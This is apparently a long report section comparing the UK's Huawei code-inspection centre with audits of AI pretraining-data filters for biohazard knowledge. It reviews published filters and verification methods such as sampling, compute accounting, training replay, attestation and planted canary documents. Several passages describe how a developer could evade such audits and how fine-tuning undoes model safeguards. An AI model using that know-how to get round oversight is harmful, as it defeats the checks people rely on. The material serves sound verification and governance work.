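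The Defence Committee thought 2027 might be too late and the government might have to move the deadline to 2025. Operators would have strongly opposed this, according to Total Telecom. The government kept to 2027. The Telecommunications (Security) Act became law in November 2021, and in October 2022 the government used it to issue directions to 35 operators, which made the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks legally binding. As of October 2026, the operators have less than fifteen months left. The deadline alone doesn't show how much equipment they have already removed.

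The Board had also expected the new law to raise the quality of equipment from every supplier, but progress has been slow. In June 2026 the government was about to put the first revision of the law's code of practice before Parliament, according to *Telecoms security and resilience*, an update from the industry's trade association, techUK. Many of the new measures will not apply until December 2029. After industry lobbying, the government also loosened a requirement for operators to have a "fully funded" plan for removing end-of-life equipment, although such equipment had been one of the centre's main worries.

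### The centre after 2021

The centre stayed open when the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G. Operators also used Huawei equipment in other networks, and in 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the government still wanted any use of that equipment to depend on a strategy that included the centre's work. However, the Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products for review.

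The Board's report of June 2021 appears to be its last public one. About two years later, City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, while culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. The department responsible did not comment. The centre was still working in Banbury then, but it was unclear whether anyone was still producing the reports, as Total Telecom also noted.

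The company that has held the centre since November 2020 is still active. It filed full accounts for 2024 and a routine confirmation of its details in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a page compiled from company records. This is only weak evidence that its engineers are still reviewing Huawei's code.

Its board of directors has changed. Sir Andrew Cahn, a former head of the government's trade promotion agency, became a director on the day the centre moved into the company and left on 31 October 2023, according to the filings in Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. The company database Endole lists three people who hold posts at both the company and Huawei's main British subsidiary. This is unsurprising, since Huawei ultimately owned the company. The centre's independence never depended on the company's directors, but the public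 has had no Board report since 2021 to show whether the protections it did depend on still operate.

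## Where could an audited data filter and the data used in training come apart?

A developer can end up with a model that was not trained on data from the approved filter, and the mistake can happen at any step from the filter's settings to the copy of the model that customers use. Ordinary errors can cause this, such as using an old settings file or leaving a folder of text unfiltered, and most of them resemble something that went wrong at Huawei. The comparison with Huawei is weakest for the training itself, because an inspector could almost never afford to repeat it.

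### A filter with published details

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built to stop language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, worked on open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights and retrain it to undo its safeguards, so the team wanted the knowledge to be missing from the start. The paper was published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

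The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, as 91.58% did in the main training data. A classifier then gives each remaining document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold removes more documents. In the team's tests, the word list alone caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only about half of the documents it flagged were ones it should have caught.

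The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights in two phases. The main phase used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages. A shorter phase, called annealing, used 50 billion more, with a larger share of scientific and instructional text. The strictest version of the filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the main data and 9.36% of the annealing data. A looser version also used the classifier in the annealing phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

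To measure the effect safely, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Someone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% of the questions right, so the team dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

| Test | No filter | Word list in both phases | Word list, with classifier added in annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
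| Hazard-related biology, choosing among four options | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Hazard-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

On one of the two biology tests, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their general ability hardly changed. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and none of the safeguards tested withstood both kinds of attack together. The models were small and fairly weak, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

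### What developers disclose

Companies that build the most advanced models publish much less. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they judged the result.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published that month, Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful. The classifier looked for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. With a classifier threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on hazard-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team reported this as a 33% reduction, measured against the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead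 over the 25% expected from guessing. They didn't report how many documents they removed. They also didn't name any released model that Anthropic had trained this way, so a customer can't tell from the post whether Anthropic filtered the data for the model they are using.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the released models' pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Its description of the data includes no threshold and no count of the documents removed. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI also roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in the training data. Outsiders can test the models' knowledge because the model weights are public, but they can't see the data or the filter.

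Other documents concentrate on the finished model. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests for malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Even good results on these tests wouldn't show which data the developer had used in training.

The public has to take the developer's word that an audited filter was used in training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) observes that claims about training data rest on trust and reputation. A later revision of *ExclaveFL* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and cites OpenAI's claim of "rigorous filtering" for GPT-5 as an example.

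### Whether the filter was used, and whether it was good

Whether the developer used the approved filter is a separate question from whether that filter removes the right material. A developer could use a poor filter exactly as approved, or submit an excellent one for approval and then train on other data. The HCSEC Oversight Board made the same distinction when it cautioned that a match between source code and binary was no evidence of good engineering.

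Even judging how well a filter works is hard. Chen and colleagues tried six types of classifier and compared five of them on artificial documents written by language models. A large model given written instructions did best. But when the team added it to their chosen classifier as a second check and trained a model on the filtered data, that model did slightly better on hazard-related questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An auditor who had tested the filters only on the artificial documents could have approved the wrong one.

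Filters are also improving. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens reduced unwanted abilities as much as removing whole documents, with less harm to useful abilities. A conscientious developer may therefore want to change its filter soon after an auditor approves it, and each change creates another version to track.

A low score on a test of the finished model doesn't prove that the developer used the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on unfiltered data, then applied circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject. These models scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice test than the filtered ones. The effect wore off quickly when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. Retesting a model after such training might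 therefore indicate whether a developer had filtered its data at all, but not whether it had used the approved filter and threshold.

### From the filter to the model in use

A developer runs the filter code over raw text to make a filtered corpus. Other software turns that text into tokens and stores them as numbers in large files. Engineers choose the mixture, which is how much to take from each collection, and the training program works through the selected data in batches. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far. The developer then trains the model further on more specialised material before publishing the weights or running the model on its own servers.

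The errors in the table are hypothetical, while the events at the centre come from the Oversight Board's reports.

| Step | An ordinary error | Counterpart at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Filter code and threshold | The filter program reads an old settings file | Components with the same version number contained different code |
| Filtered corpus | The auditor receives the filtered web pages but not a collection of scientific papers | Huawei delivered only part of its source code |
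| Tokenised files | The training program reuses files made before the filtering | Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds |
| Mixture | An engineer adds a collection that another team was supposed to filter | Huawei's teams managed different kinds of code under different rules |
| Batches | A computer with different settings loads files from the wrong list | Some build tools gave results that depended on a computer's settings |
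| Checkpoints | Engineers restart from a checkpoint made with unfiltered data | Some components needed an existing copy of another before engineers could build them |
| Later training | A specialist team adds biology text without filtering it | Huawei's patches were so large that the centre had to analyse different code for each operator |
| Served model | Customers use several versions, none of them the audited one | Four operators ran five versions of one product, and no operator could install the first verified build of another |

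*ExclaveFL*, a paper on models that several organisations train together, gives a similar example in which a data provider accidentally omits or misconfigures a step in preparing the data.

Even a careful description may not identify a filter exactly. In their main text, O'Brien and colleagues use "weak filter" for a version that applies the classifier only in the annealing phase, but in their list of released models the term refers to a model that had the classifier in both phases. In most places they write that a document goes to the classifier if it contains two or more terms from the word list, but in one sentence they require more than two, which would let a document with exactly two terms pass. Their table of annealing data gives a total of 89,061,637 documents, which is 100,000 more than the sum of its rows.

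These are small slips in an unusually open paper, and they don't undermine its results. The team released its filtering code, so readers can look up the actual rule. An auditor who approved only a written description of a filter would leave the same kind of ambiguity unresolved, so the approval has to cover the exact code, word list, classifier and settings. A threshold has meaning only for a particular classifier. Anthropic's 0.939 and the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* come from different classifiers, so readers can't tell from the numbers alone which filter is stricter.

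### A wrong threshold in 100 million documents

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, and an auditor approves a two-stage filter. A word list flags 9 million documents, and a classifier scores 5 million of those above the removal threshold of 0.01. The approved filter would therefore remove 5 million documents and leave 95 million.

The program that prepares the real training data reads an older settings file with a threshold of 0.5. Only 2 million documents score that high, so the developer removes those and keeps 98 million, including 3 million that the auditor expected to be removed.

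The wrong threshold leaves no obvious sign. The filter ran without an error message, and its code is identical to the auditor's copy because the threshold is stored in a separate file. The size of the training set may not reveal the mistake either. If the developer always meant to train on 90 million documents drawn at random from those the filter kept, the training set contains 90 million documents with either threshold. With the wrong one, about 2.8 million of them are documents that the approved filter would have removed.

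The auditor could find the error by drawing 1,000 documents at random from the training data and running the approved filter on them. The filter would remove none of them if the developer had used the right threshold, and about 31 if the developer had used the wrong one. The sample has to come from the data that the training program actually used, because the filter would also remove nothing from a clean copy prepared for the audit, even if the model had been trained on different data.

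The proportions in this example are realistic. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of annealing documents removed fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. The filter with the higher threshold removed 0.94% of the 409,935,485 documents in the main data, or about 3.9 million. The word list alone would have removed about 34.5 million. The team released a model trained with the higher threshold but did not test it, so the threshold's effect on the model's knowledge is unknown.

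### What can change after filtering

Filtering leaves the developer with less text, and the developer may want to make up the difference. O'Brien and colleagues used some documents twice so that their filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. In one version they also replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep a similar amount of science. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of documents. These are reasonable choices, but any replacement text has to go through the filter too.

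The proportions of the training data can matter even if every document has passed the filter. When OpenAI halved the weight of some biology datasets for gpt-oss, it changed how much biology the models were trained on without changing the filter. An auditor who had approved the filter would need separate records to learn of such a decision or its later reversal.

Once software has turned the text into tokens, a person can no longer check it by eye, and hashes of the original text files can't be used to identify the tokenized files. The auditor can convert the tokens back into text and run the filter again, but needs to know where each document begins and ends. In the main phase of *Deep Ignorance*, the training program processed 119,209 batches of about 4.2 million tokens each. If a developer filters individual tokens instead of documents, the auditor would learn very little from counting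 documents, because most documents stay in the corpus with a few words missing.

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models with the same design and number of weights. Four are checkpoints from the end of the main phase, one trained without a filter and three with filters of different strength. An engineer could load the wrong checkpoint when starting the annealing phase and get no error message. The records of that phase might then be perfect even though the model had already learned from 500 billion tokens of the wrong data.

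Approval of a pretraining filter would not cover the data used in later training. OpenAI describes its CBRN filter as part of pretraining. After pretraining, it trained the gpt-oss models on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, and taught them to use tools such as a web browser. A browser could also bring hazardous information into the prompt, and *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can use such information when it appears there.

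An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows how hard it is to predict the effect of later data. The team mixed deliberately false biology text into the annealing data, hoping to reduce the filtered models' hazardous knowledge further, but the models' scores on hazard-related questions often rose. The team suspected that the false text had helped the models exploit clues in the test. Further training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Much of a model's later training may be equally harmless, but an auditor would need to see the data and test the model again to be confident of that.

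Finally, the audited model may differ from the one people use. OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss to test how dangerous attackers could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes this checkpoint as having similar capabilities to the final version. OpenAI disclosed this, and anyone can repeat tests on the published weights. With a closed model, outsiders have no copy to test or compare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ensuring that evaluators have the correct model as one of the main difficulties of such checks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a company could give outside testers a weaker version, and asks how developers could guarantee that they deploy the same models that were evaluated.

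### How well the comparison holds

No published work on AI appears to have compared a training-data filter with the source code at Huawei's centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes fairly close. It proposes that inspectors visit AI developers, review their code and check that they are running authorised code, but it draws on the inspection of physical materials as its precedent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats verifying training data as an open research problem, including showing that a developer did not use particular data.

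The comparison works best for filtering, which is much like a software build. Raw text and code go in, a filtered corpus comes out, and an inspector can repeat the process and compare the results. Repeating it also takes fairly little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that creating and running their most computationally demanding filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. By their figures, running the finished filter again would take about 0.25%.

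The saving in machine time is smaller. The filtering run took 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. This proportion should fall for larger models, because they need more computation to train on each document but no more to filter it. Running the filter again may not give an identical result, since small numerical differences between computers could push a few documents across the threshold. The inspector would then have to explain the differences, as the centre did with binaries.

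Repeating the training is much harder than rebuilding the filtered corpus. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. The 128-chip cluster on which O'Brien and colleagues trained a model in about five days would need almost two years to repeat that. Even then, the auditor might not get the same weights because, as *ExclaveFL* points out, training is not fully repeatable. An auditor can therefore use the centre's basic method of rebuilding and comparing to check the filtered corpus, but not the finished model.

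If the records are poor, the auditor also has fewer other ways to check than the centre had. The centre's engineers could examine a binary directly and count its calls to unsafe functions, even when they could not match it to the source code. An auditor cannot search a model's weights in the same way for the documents it was trained on. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes techniques for examining a model's internal workings, but warns that thorough audits of the largest models are expensive and recommends combining them with audits of the training data. As at the centre, it is easier to find a problem than to show that there is none. If a model gives expert answers to hazardous questions, the auditor has found a problem, whatever the developer's records show about the filter.

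An AI auditor has an advantage over the centre, where each match covered only one version of one Huawei product. An AI developer can derive many models from one pretraining run, so evidence about that run's data would count for all of them. An undetected error in the run would also affect all of them. The auditor would still need a record connecting each model to the run and have to check what the developer added later.

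The motives also differ. Huawei had little to gain from its disordered builds, which made its own products harder to repair. An AI developer could gain from a looser filter, because it would keep more scientific text and might make the model better at biology. In the two experiments filtering did little harm, but O'Brien and colleagues warned that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Developers may also want to keep their data secret from competitors. But they have good reason to want a filter to work, since a model that helped someone build a weapon would be a disaster for the company too.

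The developer of a closed model could also hide a deliberate swap more easily than Huawei could, because it keeps the data, the checkpoints and the final weights on computers it controls. Huawei had to send its binaries to operators, who then held copies that an inspector could compare. The NCSC had good grounds for blaming Huawei's defects on poor engineering, but an AI auditor should not assume that a mismatch has an innocent cause.

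## What evidence could tie the audited filter to the training run?

An auditor can show at modest cost that the approved filter produced a particular set of files, but it is much harder to show that the developer trained the model on those files and nothing else. The most direct evidence comes from replaying parts of the training and comparing the resulting weights. In 2026 a company made this possible for every step of a training run, but only for a small model and at about five times the normal cost. For larger models, an auditor has to combine several kinds of partial evidence.

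### Rerunning the filter on randomly chosen files

The simplest check is to repeat the filtering, much as the centre's engineers repeated a build. Before training starts, the developer gives the auditor commitments to the raw text, the filter with its settings, and the tokenised files that the training program will read. The developer can do this without handing over the data by building a Merkle tree, which means hashing every document and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. If the developer later produces one document from a set of 95 million, the auditor needs only about 27 other hashes to confirm that the document was in the set at the time of the commitment.

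The auditor then picks documents at random from the committed training files and runs the approved filter on them. The filter should remove none of them. The developer has to commit to the files first, because otherwise it could learn the picks in advance and clean only those documents. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), is designed to keep both sides from influencing the choice. Its protocol combines the hash of the sealed records with a random number that a public service publishes only after the records are sealed. The prototype used locally generated random numbers instead.

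Suppose that a share *p* of the training documents should have been removed but escaped the filter. The chance that *n* random picks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a share *p* of the training documents escaped the filter, each pick misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and the error stays hidden only if every pick misses. If 1% escaped, 300 picks find at least one with about 95% probability. If 0.1% escaped, 300 picks find one with only about 26% probability, and the auditor needs about 3,000 for 95%. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 300 picks are about as informative for ten billion documents as for ten million. In the earlier example of the wrong threshold, about 3% of the training documents should not have been there, so 100 picks would probably have found one.

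The formula assumes that the auditor picks from all the documents with equal probability, which can be a poor way to look for scientific text. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data for a small language model. Its collection of scientific and mathematical text accounts for 5.3 million of the 332 million documents, or 1.6%, but for 8% of the tokens, because these documents are long. If a developer forgot to filter such a collection, and the approved filter would have removed a tenth of its documents, those documents would make up only 0.16% of the corpus. An auditor who picked 300 documents from the whole corpus would have a 38% chance of finding at least one of them, while 30 picks from that collection alone would give a 96% chance. Auditors should therefore sample each collection separately, and most heavily where hazardous text is likely.

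Rerunning a filter takes so little computation compared with training that an auditor with access to all the data would not need to sample. Sampling is useful when the developer will let the auditor read only a small part of a valuable collection.

### Looking for data missing from the list

The auditor cannot find data missing from the developer's list by sampling at random from that list. A developer could commit to a perfectly filtered corpus and also train on an unlisted folder. To look for such a folder, the auditor can compare the computation the listed data would require with the computation the chips performed.

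A standard approximation gives the first quantity:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations, and the parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the training program performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. If the chips performed 5% more operations than the records account for, the excess would be enough to train the model on another 500 billion tokens, as many as *Deep Ignorance* used in its entire main training phase.

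Measuring the chips' work to within 5% is difficult. A data centre's records may show how many hours its chips ran, but the useful work per hour varies. In tests by Donaghy and colleagues, a standard training program used 40.5% of the chips' theoretical capacity on one eight-chip machine and 26.6% on six such machines. If a developer declared 40% for its own run but achieved 42%, it could train on 500 billion extra tokens without using more chip-hours. The auditor could narrow the uncertainty by timing a short stretch of training on the same machines.

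Legitimate training practices also complicate the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A developer might declare 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, a discrepancy ten times the 5% in the example. Developers may also repeat some documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did to make up for the text they had removed, so a token count larger than the corpus is not in itself suspicious. A developer could use either practice to hide training on undeclared data unless it records exactly which operations and documents it repeated.

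*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that software in the data centre could issue certificates recording how much computation each task used. It also warns against assuming that the files entering a cluster of chips are the training data. A model inside the cluster could generate text to train another model, and a filter run only on incoming files would miss that text.

Compute accounting can put an upper limit on how much undeclared data a developer added, but it cannot show which data the model learned from. Even perfect accounting would not detect a developer replacing 500 billion listed tokens with 500 billion others, because the amount of computation would be the same. A small addition would also be hard to detect. Five billion tokens of hazardous biology would make up 0.05% of the run in the example, far below any realistic margin of error.

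### Replaying parts of the training

To detect a replacement, the auditor has to check that the listed data produced the weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, proposed that a developer keep a log of its checkpoints, the data used between them, signatures of those data, and the training settings. An auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the developer's weights. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could forge early proofs of this kind.

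*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considered using such logs to show that a developer had trained on no other dataset. A developer might first train on a private collection and only then on the approved data, so the auditor also has to check how the run began. Checking every segment between checkpoints would mean repeating the whole training run, so the auditor has to choose a few segments to check or find a test for the rest that needs less computation.

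Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a stronger log and a test that requires less computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their scheme, the developer calculates the starting weights and the order of the data from the hashes of all the documents. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. A developer that trained on one dataset would therefore have no known practical way to find a second dataset that fits the same log.

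The cheaper test uses a temporary effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a document, it predicts that document unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure the effect as:

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

The loss is a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse. If the loss is 3.0 on unseen documents and 2.8 on the document in question, the memorisation is 0.2. For documents that the developer used in a segment, the average memorisation should jump at the checkpoint that ends the segment and then fade. The test works with a 1% sample of the data and takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The team trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 8.8 billion tokens, and ran the test on it and on public research models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger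 models but weaker near the end of training.

This memorisation test is better at finding listed data that the developer left out than unlisted data that the developer added, because the auditor cannot test the model on documents it does not know about. The team secretly added 5% computer code, or 50% more text of the usual kind, to one of the 18 segments, and the test detected neither. An unusually large change in the weights indicated which segment to retrain, and retraining it revealed both additions. The team acknowledged that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection.

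A wrong filter setting is in one respect easier to detect, because it affects the whole run, so any segment the auditor chose would contain documents that the approved filter would have removed. If the total number of documents stayed the same, those documents would also have displaced about 3% of the ones on the approved list. But the smallest omission the team tested was 5%, and text similar to the rest of the corpus may change the weights less than computer code did. It is unclear whether an approximate replay could distinguish such a small difference from normal variation between honest runs.

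The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, which developers often use after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so nobody knows the data in advance.

### Getting two computers to agree

Honest runs vary because computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations affects the answer. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it first adds 0.4 to 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among thousands of small units, and different models of GPU divide it differently. Over thousands of training steps, the tiny rounding differences grow until the weights from two honest runs are clearly different.

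Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made three types of Nvidia GPU produce identical results. The developer computes with more digits than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded any value close to a rounding boundary. The auditor then rounds those values the same way. The team tested this by training an image model with 23 million weights and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step.

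Once honest repeats of a training run produce exactly the same weights, the developer and an auditor can settle a dispute quickly. They compare hashes of the weights at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half in which the disagreement began, and so on. With a hash for each of 80,000 steps, 17 comparisons would find the first step where they differ, and a judge would have to repeat only that step. The scheme is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the developer's account until an auditor objects. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run to know whether to object, so the scheme is impractical for the largest models.

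Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed that requirement for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every calculation and every batch of data, so a GPU, an ordinary processor and an Apple computer produce identical results. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days, and published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and the software for replaying any of the 80,957 steps. One auditor could not repeat the whole run on a single machine, so the company hopes many people will each check a few steps. The published hash for a step is an unverified claim by the company until someone replays that step.

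An exact replay of a training step would be powerful evidence in a filter audit because the auditor could run the approved filter on every document in the step. A typical step of the Open-1B run used 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents of average length. If 0.1% of the documents throughout the run had escaped the filter, one step would contain at least one of them with about 97% probability, compared with 26% for 300 documents picked separately. If the developer had instead put the hazardous text into only a few steps, the auditor would have to replay many steps, and the sampling formula would apply to steps instead of documents.

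Each step took about 28 seconds on the 48 chips, so it would probably take more than 20 minutes on a single chip of the same kind. The auditor may also have to start from the previous checkpoint and work through up to 99 earlier steps. That amount of computation is manageable, but the developer would need far more, because the exact method made training about five times slower than a standard program on the same machines. At that rate, the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b would become more than 10 million. By the formula for training computation, Open-1B needed about 1,500 times less computation than the example with 100 billion weights, so its success is weak evidence that the largest developers could do the same.

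An auditor with the same type of chip as the developer can avoid some of this cost, because existing software can often make one type of chip give repeatable results. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced a total of 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. By their figures, a small sample can easily miss bad steps in a short run. If an auditor checks 10 random steps in a run of 200, the chance of selecting a single bad step is 5%. If 10 steps are bad, the chance of selecting at least one is 41%.

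The team tried to improve on choosing steps at random by concentrating checks on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. In runs on a model with 7 billion weights, these included 9 of the 15 steps on which the team had altered the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights), but only 1 of the 15 on which it had skipped the adjustment. When the team set the number of checks to give a 90% chance of selecting a bad step, the method cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two tests and increased it by 38% in another. To set that number, the team had to know where the bad steps were, which a real auditor would not. The prototype also checks that a step used the recorded batch of data, but it doesn't check that the batch came from the committed dataset, which a filter audit would need to do.

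### Attested hardware

So far, the auditor has needed to handle the developer's data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the auditor only hashes and running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster has no outside connection or permanent storage, so the auditor learns the result but cannot keep the data.

Protected hardware is another way to keep the data secret. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the computer, and even from the computer's owner. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that an outsider can trace to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets the outsider confirm that a particular program is running on a genuine chip.

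Filtering suits such hardware because it is a limited task with clear inputs and outputs. The protected program could hash the raw text, the settings and the filtered files, then sign a record connecting all three. A protected training program could reject any file not in the record. The auditor would then have evidence of both the filtering and the training without reading the documents.

The evidence would depend on what the hardware hashed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes a GPU report that identifies the chip's firmware and driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says the main processor adds a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Neither would automatically cover a settings file that the filter opened later, so a filter that read an old threshold from it could run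 with a valid attestation unless its designers had made it hash the settings too.

The technology is also changing quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged it more suitable for tasks on one GPU than for whole frontier training runs, because the available versions did not support several GPUs working together. By August, the Blackwell benchmark paper described a system that encrypts the links between several GPUs. A frontier run connects thousands of chips across many machines, so protecting the links within one system covers only some of the run's connections.

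The slowdown is small when a finished model answers users' questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts it below 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. The slowdown could be larger in training because the chips exchange much more data.

Some designs keep most of the training outside the protected hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning system in which the developer trains on ordinary GPUs and gives the customer hashes of intermediate results. The customer later chooses a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and a protected processor recomputes that part. The customer learns whether the results match but never receives the weights. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work similarly for a privacy-preserving kind of training. A protected processor keeps the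 model's state and repeats randomly chosen parts of the GPU's work. Both designs check only samples, and the first also accepts small numerical differences, so neither gives the certainty of a complete exact replay.

Attestation also depends on the manufacturer and on its keys staying secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers could lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracted the attestation key from even one GPU. The developer has physical control of the chips, so an auditor who suspects deliberate deception should not rely on attestation alone.

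### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a certain result, and it does not reveal the secret numbers in the calculation. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that training on the committed data produced the committed weights, without showing either to the auditor. Unlike attestation, such a proof would not depend on a chip manufacturer.

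Such proofs currently take too long to be practical for large models. Srivastava and colleagues report that a 2024 system took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for an image model with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15 minutes per step for the same system. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would require more than two years, and each of Open-1B's steps was far larger. Researchers have applied such proofs to language models, but only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small fraction of the weights.

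Liang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by proving something more limited, the finished model's score on a test. The auditor specifies the kind of test but chooses the test material only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and the auditor could check the proof in less than half a second.

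In a filter audit, such a proof could show that a secret model did badly on hazardous questions its developer had not seen in advance. It would not show why, because by design it does not cover the training. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights with rounded values. The auditor would need separate evidence that customers were using a model with the same weights.

### Testing the finished model

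Hazardous-knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather and need no access to the training data. But *Deep Ignorance* showed in its circuit-breaking experiment that a low score does not prove that the developer filtered the data. To learn about the filter, the auditor needs questions whose answers the model could have learned only from particular documents.

An auditor could take documents that the filter should have removed and test whether the model predicts them suspiciously well, a method called membership inference. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this cannot provide convincing proof. A model may predict a document well because it was trained on similar ones. To find out how often this causes a false alarm, the auditor would have to train comparable models without the document, which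 is far too expensive for a large model.

Planted documents can solve this problem if the auditor chooses their contents at random. Suppose the auditor invents a laboratory, lists 1,000 towns where it might have opened, and picks one at random. The auditor then adds several articles to the raw data saying the laboratory opened there. After training, the auditor tests how strongly the model connects the laboratory with each town. If the model was not trained on the articles, the chosen town has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The 999 unused towns provide the comparison, so the auditor does not have to train a second model.

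Two recent papers describe ways to detect whether a model was trained on marked text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to planted phrases and to matching phrases that nobody planted. A standard statistical test then limits false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 1%. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses specially reworded copies of real documents, and detected academic abstracts and blog articles in pretraining data. STAMP needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which a developer may not disclose.

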